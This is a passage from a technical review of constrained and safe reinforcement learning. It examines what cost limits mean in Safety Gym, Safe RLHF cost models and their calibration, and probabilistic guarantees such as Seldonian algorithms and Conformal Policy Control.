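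The slope of a trade-off curve is the reward the agent gains when the limit rises by one. If the curve shows the best achievable reward, this slope is the shadow price. The slope varied between tasks and within them. In the Button task, where the robot presses a series of buttons, it was fairly constant. For the one-legged Hopper, the curve was steep for limits below about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again above that.

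The Hopper curve probably doesn't show the best achievable trade-off. The true curve can't flatten and then become steeper, according to Paternain and colleagues' argument about mixing policies. The dip suggests that training missed better policies in the middle of the range, though Spoor and colleagues smoothed the curves, which could have distorted them.

The results for the plain update show how differently the same two limits affected the four navigation tasks.

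| Task | Estimated multiplier for a limit of 25 | Reward at a limit of 25 | Reward at a limit of 10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 41.8 | 42.4 | +2% |
| Goal | 2.31 | 22.8 | 6.6 | −71% |
| Button | 4.33 | 5.6 | 0.5 | −92% |
| Push | 0.73 | 4.4 | 0.6 | −87% |

Tightening the limit from 25 to 10 made no real difference in Circle but removed most of the reward in the other three tasks. The estimated multipliers also differ by a factor of six across tasks, even though Spoor and colleagues used Stooke and colleagues' correction for the scale of the reward. This is strong evidence that a penalty coefficient tuned on one task will not produce the same amount of harm on another. A limit allows the same amount of expected harm in any task, but you can't tell from the limit how hard it will be to meet.

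The fixed multipliers often missed their targets. In Circle, the multiplier of 0.8 should have produced a cost of about 25 but produced 4.75, which Spoor and colleagues attribute to smoothing the curve. But in the Ant task, where a four-legged body runs, the multiplier chosen for a limit of 400 gave an average cost of 506.

In Circle, the fixed multiplier kept harm far below the limit, which was arguably a good result. It earned a reward of 45.2 with measured harm of 4.75, while the PID controller earned 46.1 with measured harm of 23.4. Spoor and colleagues rank the PID controller best there because it earned the most reward within the limit. But it earned only 2% more reward and caused about five times as much harm, which few people would choose if they saw both results.

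In the Goal task, no method met the limit of 25. The average cost was 25.5 with both the fixed multiplier and the plain update, and 30.8 with the PID controller. A person would probably accept a miss of 0.5. Across all tasks and limits, the average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of 16 cases with a fixed multiplier, 4 with the plain update and 7 with the PID controller.

This is weak evidence against PID control, because Spoor and colleagues tried only one set of PID settings, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero. At that value of K_P, an overshoot of 15 adds only 0.0015 to the multiplier, so the proportional term had almost no effect. Stooke and colleagues mostly used K_P values of 0.25 and 1. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that trying more settings would be informative.

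Some runs can also exceed the limit even when the average cost is within it. Spoor and colleagues averaged each cost over episodes, the last 5% of training and ten seeds. With a limit of 400 in the HalfCheetah task, training with the fixed multiplier gave an average cost of 284, but the standard deviation between runs was 428. Spoor and colleagues ask whether developers should train with a stricter limit than they need, to make the final model more likely to meet the actual limit.

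They recommend testing methods at several limits and suggest two or three for each task, such as 15 and 40 for Goal and 50 and 150 for Button. They don't suggest 25 for any task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) also favors a different limit for each task. When its researchers used a limit of 20 for every task, rewards in Push and Button fell to near zero with every method, so they learned little from comparing the methods.

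Scaling the limit to the task's difficulty makes sense for comparing algorithms, but it is a poor way to decide how much harm to allow. A broken vase is the same loss to its owner however hard the robot's task was. If the robot can't do a task well within an acceptable limit, the developer may have to conclude that it isn't ready for that task.

### Limits as a share of time

Roy and colleagues avoid some of the arbitrariness by stating each limit as a share of time. Their game character was allowed to spend at most 1% of its time in lava, 1% above a speed limit, 1% low on energy, 10% looking away from a marker and 40% off the ground.

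This makes it possible to compare adjustable multipliers with the hand-picked weights in their earlier searches.

| Method | Requirements | Runs | Steps per run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked weights | 1 | 7 | 3 million | All met the requirement, and many did the job well |
| Hand-picked weights | 2 | 49 | 3 million | 2 met both and did the job well |
| Hand-picked weights | 3 | 343 | 3 million | None met all three and did the job well |
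| Adjustable multipliers | 1 | 5 for each of five requirements | 3 million | Met each requirement and did the job |
| Adjustable multipliers | 5 | 5 | 10 million | Met all five but failed at the job |
| Adjustable multipliers | 5, plus reaching the goal in 99% of episodes | 5 | 10 million | Met all the requirements and did the job |

The largest search over hand-set weights used about a billion steps and found none that worked. The final set of constrained runs used 50 million steps and handled more requirements. The comparison isn't quite fair, since each constrained run was longer and had help that the hand-weighted runs lacked. Still, handling a harder problem in about a twentieth of the steps is good evidence that adjusting the weights automatically works better than searching a coarse grid.

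Without a requirement to reach the goal, the character settled into trivial behavior that satisfied all five limits, so Roy and colleagues had to require success too. They got the best results when that requirement's multiplier also raised the weight on the ordinary reward, which let the character make progress on the task before it had learned to satisfy the limits.

An impossible limit can cause worse trouble. For the first 7.5 million steps, Roy and colleagues required the character never to touch the ground, then replaced this with a requirement it could meet. The multiplier kept growing while the limit was impossible to meet, until the policy updates became so large that performance collapsed and didn't recover. Forcing all the weights to add up to 1 prevented the collapse. A developer who sets too strict a limit may therefore get a broken or idle model, with no warning that the limit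 was the cause.

A limit stated as a share of time is easy to understand, but Roy and colleagues still adjusted their numbers to suit the setting. In a larger game world with buildings and mountains, they lowered the required success rate from 99% to 80% and tightened the limit on time spent in lava from 1% to 0.1%. The character met all its requirements there after up to 50 million steps.

### Two policies with the same average

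Suppose one policy takes 20 unsafe steps in every episode, and another takes 400 in 5% of episodes and none in the rest. Both average 20 per episode, but whether each is acceptable depends on the kind of limit.

| Limit | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| An average of at most 25 unsafe steps | Meets it (20) | Meets it (20) |
| An average of at most 25 over the worst 10% of episodes | Meets it (20) | Breaks it (200) |
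| At most 25 in every episode | Meets it | Breaks it in 5% of episodes |
| At most a 10% chance of any unsafe step in an episode | Breaks it (100%) | Meets it (5%) |

The worst-tail limit in the second row caps conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. The erratic policy has 400 unsafe steps in 5% of episodes and none in the rest, so its worst 10% of episodes average 200. Wachi and colleagues call the limit in the third row "almost sure", meaning it must hold with probability one.

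The last row reverses the ranking, so developers can't choose between these limits until they know how the harm adds up. If each unsafe step causes a small scratch, the erratic policy is worse because it sometimes causes 400 scratches. If a single unsafe step causes a fatal crash, later ones add no harm, and the erratic policy is far safer.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) showed that training with a limit on average safety cost can produce erratic policies. It used a double-pendulum balancing task designed so that better performance incurred more safety cost. The trained policies pursued the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but some episodes incurred about as much safety cost as if there had been no limit.

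In Safety Gym, where two simulated robots had to reach a goal, methods with an average limit also lowered the average cost, but individual episodes regularly broke the limit. PID control of the multiplier made training more stable but gave similar final results in these experiments, which makes sense because it enforces the same average limit more smoothly.

To limit harm in every episode, Sootla and colleagues let the agent see how much of its budget is left. If the budget is 25 unsafe steps, an agent that has taken ten sees that 60% remains and can act more cautiously. If it exceeds the budget, a large penalty replaces its reward for the rest of the episode. With an infinite penalty, the best policy would never exceed the budget, as long as some policy can stay within it. In practice the penalty must be finite, so someone again has to pick a number by hand. Values from 100 to 100,000 gave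 broadly similar results on the double pendulum, though the largest produced a few more bad episodes.

With this method, only a few episodes in the Safety Gym tasks exceeded the limit. Most episodes earned as much reward as with the plain multiplier, but the average was lower, apparently because the agent put safety ahead of the task in a few of them. A limit on the worst tail gave results in between. It worked fairly well for both Safety Gym robots but failed on a robot arm task.

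Because the agent observes the budget, a developer can also change it after training. Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies on random budgets from 5 to 100, then tested them at 40 and 80. The policies kept to both budgets without retraining. Changing a penalty coefficient or an ordinary limit would usually require another training run.

### Limits during training

All these limits can apply to the finished policy or to the whole of training. The difference matters little in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, but a robot that learns in a real building can do damage while it learns.

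The standard loop offers little protection early on, because the multiplier starts to rise only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Stooke and colleagues note that proofs of convergence require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, so many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect. Some methods deliberately loosen the limit at first. *Safety Modulation* (2025) starts with a multiple of the stated limit (a limit of 25 might start at 50) and lowers it steadily, so that the agent can explore before its estimates of harm are reliable.

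Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost per step over all of training. For episodes of 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 per episode equals 0.025 per step. This average counts every unsafe step, but it can hide a bad start. For example, a run that averages 75 unsafe steps per episode for the first fifth of training and 12.5 for the rest has an overall rate of 0.025. They also point out that common algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep having accidents to learn from them.

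### A limit of zero

*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that any positive limit builds in an arbitrary notion of "acceptable risk". The amount of violation an agent needs in order to learn varies greatly between tasks, so the limit is partly a tuning setting. The paper proposes a limit of zero for serious harms, such as car accidents.

Costs are never negative, so if the average cost is zero, every episode has a cost of zero. A limit of zero on the average is therefore equivalent to a limit of zero on the worst tail or on every episode. A limit of zero also means the same thing regardless of how long the episodes are or how large each cost is.

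The ordinary multiplier works badly with a limit of zero. Every accident raises it and nothing lowers it, because the cost can't fall below zero. The usual proof of a zero duality gap also doesn't apply, because it needs a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit. Where some risk is unavoidable, as in driving, the only way to meet a limit of zero is to avoid the activity.

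## What does a limit mean when a model scores the harm?

No program can count a chatbot's harmful answers as exactly as a simulator can count collisions. Developers can instead train a cost model, which scores each response for harm, and set a limit on that score. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF*, which combines safe reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

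### From labels to a limit

Paid workers first labeled each response harmful or harmless. A response counted as harmless only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The workers then ranked responses to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harm. A thorough answer to a question about becoming a serial killer would rank high on both. Keeping the rankings separate made the job a little easier. Workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harm, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking.

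The helpfulness rankings train the reward model. The cost model, C, learns from the harm rankings and the labels together. For each pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, training tries to minimize

−ln σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − ln σ(s₁ · C(y₁)) − ln σ(s₂ · C(y₂)).

Here s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled harmless, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. The first term pushes the two scores apart. It can't determine where zero is, because adding 10 to every score leaves all the differences unchanged. The other two terms set the zero point by pushing the scores of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it.

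A score of zero represents an imaginary borderline response. For a response with score C, σ(C) is the model's estimate of the probability that it is more harmful than the borderline one. This is 88% for a score of 2 and 12% for a score of −2.

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to score 0 or less. They judged this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

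E[C(y)] + d ≤ 0.

The limit on the average score is thus −d. They set it to 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. The multiplier follows the loop in the previous section, except that the update applies to its logarithm, which keeps it positive:

ln λ ← ln λ + α · λ · (E[C(y)] + d).

Suppose the limit is −3, the running average is −1, λ is 1 and the step size α is 0.04. The logarithm of λ rises by 0.08, so λ becomes 1.08. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that take images as well as text.

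The method still has a penalty coefficient, β, for drift from the reference policy. Dai and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 and used the previous round's model as the reference for each new round.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model even for 2023, in three rounds. Many of their test prompts were designed to provoke harmful answers. Workers judged 53.08% of Alpaca's responses to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca.

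This is a large improvement, but the limit can't explain all of it. Each round also used new human labels and a new cost model, and from the second round on, the researchers added prompts that had successfully attacked the model.

Their comparison with fixed coefficients is more informative about the limit itself. They trained models on reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, using multiples of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and asked GPT-4 to compare the resulting models with Alpaca. Multiples of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality but worsened the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

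A finer search might have closed this gap, because a coefficient equal to the right multiplier should lead to the same policy when there is a drift penalty. The result is better evidence that a good coefficient is hard to guess than that none exists.

### Would a reader understand "d = 0"?

Training a model with d = 0 means aiming for an average score of 0 or less. Readers can infer very little from this limit about how often the model misbehaves, as these invented policies show.

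| Scores | Share above 0 | Average | Limit of 0 | Limit of −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at −2, 10% at +15 | 10% | −0.3 | Meets it | Breaks it |
| 60% at −1, 40% at +1 | 40% | −0.2 | Meets it | Breaks it |
| All at −2 | 0% | −2.0 | Meets it | Breaks it |
| 80% at −6, 20% at +5 | 20% | −3.8 | Meets it | Meets it |

The first policy gives a very harmful response one time in ten and still meets a limit of 0, because the mildly good scores of the other nine outweigh it. Under a limit of −3, the policy with no responses above 0 fails, while one with 20% above 0 passes. A policy can offset harmful responses by making its harmless ones score as even more harmless. This couldn't happen in Safety Gym, where a safe step always scores zero.

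A limit on the worst tail of responses would catch the first policy, but it would still be in the cost model's units. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) defines safety for each response separately, as a cost of 0 or less, which is probably closer to what a reader would assume "d = 0" means. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that even the average cost stays within the limit.

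The units also change from one cost model to the next. After the first round, Dai and colleagues added a term to the cost model's training that pulls all scores towards zero, so a score of −3 may correspond to quite different responses on the first and second cost models. A limit of 0 is less affected, because stretching or shrinking the scale leaves zero in place.

The sign of d can mislead because papers define it in opposite ways. Dai and colleagues add d to the average cost, so raising d from 0 to 3 makes the limit stricter. In papers that require the average cost to be at most d, the same change makes the limit looser.

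A limit on a cost score still has one advantage over a penalty coefficient, because its meaning doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Like a number of nats, though, the limit has a unit but doesn't describe an outcome that anyone outside the project would recognize.

### Do the scores match human judgments?

A cost model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people label responses harmful. For example, people should label as harmful about 12% of the responses to which it gives a 12% chance of being harmful. To check this, a developer would sample responses from the trained model, have people label them, group them by score, and compare the share labeled harmful in each group with σ(C). The developer would need to repeat the check after each round of training, because training changes the model's responses and rewards those that exploit the cost model's mistakes.

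If σ(C) were calibrated, the developer could set a much better limit by using the average of σ(C) instead of the average of C. A limit of 0.05 would mean that people should find about one response in twenty harmful, and very low scores could no longer cancel out very high ones. The first policy in the table would give harmful responses about 21% of the time, since nearly all of its responses at +15 and 12% of those at −2 would be harmful.

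Nobody seems to have published such a check for a Safe RLHF cost model. Dai and colleagues report accuracy, which is a weaker test. Their three cost models correctly classified 96%, 85% and 86% of test responses as harmful or harmless, and identified the more harmful of two responses about 75% of the time.

An accuracy of 86% is far too low for measuring rare harm. Suppose people would find 2.45% of responses harmful, and the cost model misclassifies 14% of the harmful responses and 14% of the harmless ones. It would flag 15.8% of all responses as harmful, and nearly nine in ten of those would be false alarms. The 2.45% that Dai and colleagues report is informative because people labeled the responses.

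Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) compared cost models with human verdicts in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*. They trained a new cost model, which gives scores between 0 and 1, on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, without any rankings. They then had a Safe RLHF model and their own model respond to 1,000 prompts, scored the responses with both cost models, and asked experts to judge them.

| Responses from | Cost model | Labeled safe by the cost model | Of those, judged safe by experts |
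|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 94 | 86 (91%) |
| Safe RLHF | New | 786 | 714 (91%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF's | 230 | 217 (94%) |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF | New | 898 | 842 (94%) |

Experts agreed with the two cost models' "safe" labels about equally often, but the models differed greatly in false alarms. Safe RLHF's cost model flagged at least 628 of the Safe RLHF model's responses that experts considered safe. Pandit and colleagues attribute these false alarms to sensitivity to keywords. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the response advises calling a locksmith. Safe RLHF's cost model rated the response unsafe, while the new one rated it safe.

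These figures are hard to reconcile with Dai and colleagues' results, in which most of the final model's responses scored below zero. Harder prompts may explain some of the difference, as may the way each team turned scores into verdicts. The new cost model also had an advantage, because the same team wrote the labeling rules, built the training data and assembled the test prompts. XSTest is an outside benchmark of 450 prompts, some harmful and some that only sound harmful. On it, the new cost model still came close to the human verdicts, while the old one misclassified most of the harmless requests.

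Pandit and colleagues also argue that rankings distort the zero point. Five responses produce ten rankings but only five labels, so the rankings could push a safe response above zero just because it is the worst of a safe group. However, the loss published by Dai and colleagues includes both responses' labels with every ranking, giving twenty label terms for ten rankings. With that loss, if each score could vary freely, the worst of a group of safe responses would never end up above zero. Real cost models can still score responses incorrectly, as the lock-picking example shows, but probably for other reasons.

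Dai and colleagues had tried using a plain safety classifier to produce cost scores and found that it reduced harm much less than their combined cost model. The two teams therefore disagree about whether labels alone are enough. Neither result shows that the scores are calibrated, because sorting them into safe and unsafe can't show whether a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance of harm.

### A fixed penalty with a limit inside it

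Pandit and colleagues also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. In the notation used so far, their method maximizes

J_r(π) − λ · max(0, J_c(π) − d).

This penalty stops at the limit, so its coefficient only has to be large enough, whereas an ordinary fixed penalty needs a precisely chosen coefficient because it keeps rewarding lower harm scores however low they get. The developer still sets a limit but no longer needs an algorithm to adjust the coefficient, λ.

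The paper proves that the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible size of the reward. If rewards can also be negative, the proof requires λ to be at least 2R/ε. With rewards between 0 and 10, guaranteeing an overshoot of at most 0.01 takes a coefficient of 1,000. In practice, the team tried several values and chose a moderate coefficient, so the method still needed some of the tuning that limits are supposed to remove. Although the paper's title includes the word "certifiable", the limit still applies only to the average response.

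On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers, the new cost model rated 106 of the new model's responses safe, compared with 22 for Safe RLHF. But the new model was trained against that cost model, so these ratings are a poor measure of its safety. People compared the two models' responses to 1,172 prompts and judged the new model's less harmful 677 times, Safe RLHF's 455 times, and the two equal 40 times. The new model still did better, but by much less than the cost model's ratings suggest. The experiment changed both the cost model and the penalty, so its results can't separate the fixed penalty's contribution from the cost model's.

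### Limits without a separate cost model

In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, Du, Kong and Srikant (2025) remove the separate reward and cost models. Like Dai and colleagues, they start with a limit of 0 on the cost of every response, find it too hard to enforce with a neural network, and relax it to a limit of 0 on the average cost.

Their method relies on the formula for the best policy under a drift penalty. If training multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then the change in probability reveals the reward. The researchers first train a model on the helpfulness rankings alone, using direct preference optimization. They then train a second model on the harm rankings. If the first model gives a response probability π_r(y) and the second gives it π(y), the implied cost is

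c(y) = (β/λ) · ln( π_r(y)/π(y) ) + a constant for each prompt.

For example, if β is 0.1, λ is 0.5 and the second stage makes a response 100 times rarer, the response's implied cost is 0.92 plus the constant. This method uses less memory than Safe RLHF because it needs two trained models instead of three.

The constant cancels out whenever the method compares two responses to the same prompt. This is convenient for training, but a developer can't tell from rankings alone whether the average cost is below 0. The zero point has to come from another source, such as the harmful-or-harmless labels in Safe RLHF. Du and colleagues say they chose 0 as the limit "for simplicity", which is fine for a proof but gives an outsider no reason to think that 0 separates acceptable from unacceptable behavior.

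They prove bounds on how far the trained policy can exceed the limit, and they tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, the data from Dai and colleagues' project, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit false answers. The method balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than one earlier method that also needs two models, and about as well as a variant of that earlier method. The comparison measures this trade-off but not how often the model causes harm.

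### Applying the limit at inference

A developer can also apply a limit without further training the language model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one method, called LARA. For each prompt, the program samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest r − λc. The average cost falls as λ rises, so a simple search on a small set of prompts can find a λ that meets the limit.

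The team tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using prompts from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. The results below are for Llama with 20 samples per prompt.

| Limit on average cost | λ found | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.4 | −4.52 |
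| −5.00 | None | Out of reach |

The average cost met every achievable limit. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 makes the multiplier λ ten times larger, so the developer can see that the limit is close to the best this model can do. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, an impossible limit made training fail.

Readers can learn little about a model's safety from these limits. For the main experiments, Chittepu and colleagues chose −4 for Llama, because its average harm score was already low, and 0.8 for Qwen, because it needed a more permissive limit. If zero marked the border between harmless and harmful, a limit of 0.8 would let Qwen's average response be harmful. Each limit requires only a modest improvement on the model's starting point, which is enough to test the algorithm but not to set a safety standard.

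The Llama results show that scores carry over poorly between cost models. With no safety penalty, choosing the best of 20 responses gave an average cost of −3.50, well below zero. But when the researchers scored unpenalized responses with a cost model from Dai and colleagues' project, they described those responses as highly harmful.

Chittepu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses to 1,024 prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. Both ratings barely changed whether λ was zero, the value LARA found, or much higher. The researchers argue that GPT-4o-mini mixes the two qualities, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. They recommend relying on those models instead. They may be right, but the cost model may also register differences that hardly matter to people. Human ratings would help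 settle this.

### Finding a threshold by experiment

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) chose their thresholds by measuring an outcome. They were concerned that a reward stops being a good guide once a model pursues it too far, a problem Gao and colleagues had measured. They looked for the "proxy point", where a higher reward starts to make the true result worse, and used it as a threshold.

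The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a real reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same purpose, such as asking a question. In each of ten runs, the researchers trained the model on one of these rewards with no drift penalty and tracked a separate evaluation score. The score rose and then fell with both rewards. A surface fitted to all ten runs peaked at a wording reward of 0.23 and a purpose reward of 0.48. These values differed from the peaks for each reward alone.

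The most successful version of the method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding both rewards at those thresholds. It beat training with fixed weights, even though those weights also came from a search of ten runs, and it held up better when training lasted three times as long. Thresholds 10% higher or lower gave worse results. The version closest to an ordinary safety limit, which maximizes the combined reward while capping each part, did less well because its training was unstable.

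Each run took 8 to 10 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so finding the thresholds took 80 to 100 hours before the final training could begin. Adjusting the thresholds during a single run of about 20 hours worked well too, but the team cautions that only a small range of thresholds was achievable in this task, so the search had a fair chance of starting near a good answer.

Either search needs access to the true result, which was unusually easy to get in this experiment. The evaluation score averaged six automatic measures of wording and variety. The researchers picked these measures because pursuing either reward too far would lower them, and did not intend the score to represent human preferences. Human judges would have to provide new ratings for every check. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method with a learned reward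 model and still needed a second, trusted model to find the turning point.

Moskovitz and colleagues had a better reason for choosing 0.23 than anyone has given for a cost limit of −3 or 0.8, because they measured what happened above and below 0.23. The number is still specific to one model, one dataset and one pair of rewards, and a developer who changed any of them would have to repeat the search.

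## Can the setting be a probability of harm?

A cost-model score means little outside the project that produced it, but most people can understand a probability of harm. Developers can use such a probability as a setting if somebody can recognize the harm when it happens and they have enough cases to estimate how often it happens.

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, proposed a framework for this. They call their algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a measure of bad behavior, g, which is zero or less when the behavior is acceptable, and a permitted chance of error, δ. The algorithm must satisfy

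Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where D is the training data and a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns for that data.

For a medical chatbot, g might be the share of answers that harm patients, minus 1%. If δ is 0.05 and many hospitals each run the algorithm on their own data, at most about one in twenty should end up with a chatbot that harms patients in more than 1% of answers. The 1% limits the probability that an answer causes harm, while δ limits the chance that the algorithm returns a chatbot that exceeds 1%. Calling a chatbot "95% safe" could easily confuse the two.

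### A test the model can fail

A Seldonian algorithm splits its data in two. It uses one part to train a candidate policy that it predicts will be acceptable, and the other to calculate an upper bound on g that should hold with probability 1 − δ. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate; otherwise it returns "no solution found". The split matters because a policy that looks best on some data usually looks better on that data than it really is.

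In one test, Thomas and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their scores on nine entrance exams. Three standard methods tended to predict grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% confidence.

Another test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes. The algorithm could change a patient's insulin doses before meals, but only if it was confident that low blood sugar would not become worse than under the current doses. In 200 trials it never returned a policy that broke this rule, and it could improve on the current doses with one to five months of data. A comparison algorithm had a reward that penalized low blood sugar but no safety test, and it often made low blood sugar more common. That algorithm picked whichever policy looked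 best on the data, so the result is better evidence for using a held-out test than for preferring limits to penalties in general.

The user only has to recognize bad behavior, not know which policies cause it. But Thomas and colleagues say that their framework does nothing about harms the user never considered.

### The language model version

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the idea to Safe RLHF, in a method called HC-RLHF. After training, the program scores the model's responses to 4,000 held-out prompts with a cost model and calculates

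upper bound = average score + t · s / √4,000,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. If s were 5, the bound would be 0.10 above the average. A model that averaged −0.20 would then pass a limit of 0, while one that averaged −0.05 would fail. Training aims for a larger margin than the test requires, so that the final model is likely to pass.

The researchers ran the method 30 times on a small model, with a limit of 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 resulting models passed the test and met the limit on a larger set of held-out data. Thirty independent successes would be just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%, but these runs used resampled data, so they weren't fully independent. Because every model met the limit, the experiment also can't show how well the test catches models that exceed it.

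In a separate experiment, the researchers compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits, running each method once per limit. Both methods met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF met −9 and −12. Llama models trained with each method also responded to 100 prompts, and GPT-4o-mini compared their responses. It rated the HC-RLHF response less harmful 46 times and the Safe RLHF response less harmful 29 times, with 25 ties.

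HC-RLHF has a more basic problem with its units, because its cost model learns only from rankings, without the labels that set the zero point in Safe RLHF. The method gives 90% confidence that the average score is below 0, but 0 is not based on human judgments of harm. If people labeled each held-out response harmful or harmless, the same test would put a limit on the actual probability of harm.

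### Conformal Policy Control

A Seldonian algorithm can certify a model or withhold it. Conformal Policy Control, the method that Prinster and colleagues developed, can also make an unsafe model usable by pulling it back towards a safe one. The name comes from conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods that use past errors to give guarantees about new cases. It works in five steps:

1. Start with a safe policy, π₀, whose harm rate is no higher than the risk tolerance, α.
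2. Record the safe policy's actions and whether each one caused harm, and set some of these records aside as calibration data.
3. Train a new policy, π, by any method.
4. Use the calibration data to find how far the new policy may depart from the safe one before estimated harm exceeds α.
5. Run the new policy through a filter that enforces this cap.

The cap, M, applies to the likelihood ratio, which is a response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the safe one. (Prinster and colleagues write β for the cap, but it is not a penalty coefficient.) The capped policy is

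π_M(y) = min( π(y), M · π₀(y) ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The program can estimate the capped policy's harm rate before anyone uses that policy. If the capped policy would give a response twice as often as the safe policy did, each record of that response counts twice. The program also adds one imaginary record, with the worst possible outcome and the largest weight, to allow for the unknown next case. It tries caps from smallest to largest and stops before the estimate exceeds α.

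Suppose a safe policy gives a bold answer 10% of the time and a cautious answer otherwise, while the new policy is bold 80% of the time. In 1,000 calibration records, 20 of the 100 bold answers caused harm and none of the cautious ones did. The risk tolerance is 5%.

| Cap, M | Share of bold answers | Highest ratio after rescaling | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 10% | 1.0 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 2.0 | 4.2% |
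| 0.62 | 24% | 2.4 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3 | 7.0% |
| 8 | 80% | 8.0 | 16.7% |

The program would choose a cap of about 0.62. With only 100 records in the same proportions, the imaginary record would carry more weight, and the program would allow bold answers only 17% of the time.

The value of M is easy to misread because it applies before the probabilities are divided by Z, which raises them all. With a cap of 0.62, bold answers end up 2.4 times as likely as before, even though the cap seems to make every response rarer. The ratio after rescaling shows how far the policy has moved.

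The filter is rejection sampling. The program draws a response from the new policy, keeps it with probability min(1, M · π₀(y)/π(y)), and otherwise draws again. In the example, it keeps every cautious answer and about 8% of the bold ones, which takes an average of 3.8 draws per answer. It could instead draw from the safe policy and reject some of the cautious answers, which takes an average of 2.4 draws. The average number of draws then equals the highest ratio after rescaling, so a ratio of 100 would take 100 draws per answer.

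Because the filter works after training, a developer can change α without retraining the model. They can also apply the filter to a model that somebody else trained, if they can calculate the probability of each response under both policies.

Prinster and colleagues prove that average harm is at most α plus an error term, which is small if replacing one calibration record would barely change the chosen cap. The proof assumes exact weights for the records, which would take too long to compute. The program approximates them, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover the version they tested.

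### Medical answers and synthetic molecules

The medical experiment tested the calibration method without the ratio cap. It used GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to about 4,850 medical questions, with each answer split into separate claims. A program deleted claims whose confidence scores fell below a cutoff, and the method chose the cutoff that should keep the average share of false claims at or below α.

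A stricter cutoff can raise the share of false claims in an answer. If an answer has one false claim with a score of 0.9 and three true ones with scores of 0.6, a cutoff of 0.5 keeps all four claims, 25% of which are false, while a cutoff of 0.8 keeps only the false one. The program therefore starts with the strictest cutoff and loosens it until the estimated share of false claims would exceed α.

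Prinster and colleagues tried 20 risk tolerances from 0.5% to 10% and averaged the results over 25 random splits of the data. The share of false claims stayed at or below the tolerance at every level. The answers kept at least as many true claims as those from two other methods, and often many more. This is a good result for a setting that a doctor could understand. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo decided which claims were false by checking them against reference answers. Also, a false claim about a rare side effect counts the same as one about a lethal dose.

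The biomolecular experiment did use the ratio cap. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens for a synthetic problem that imitates the search for better antibodies. Some sequences were infeasible, like proteins that a laboratory can't produce. Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals soon rose above 80%. The cap let the researchers control that share by changing α. Tolerances above 0.6 led to slightly better sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 60% makes sense here only because a failure does no harm beyond wasting a test.

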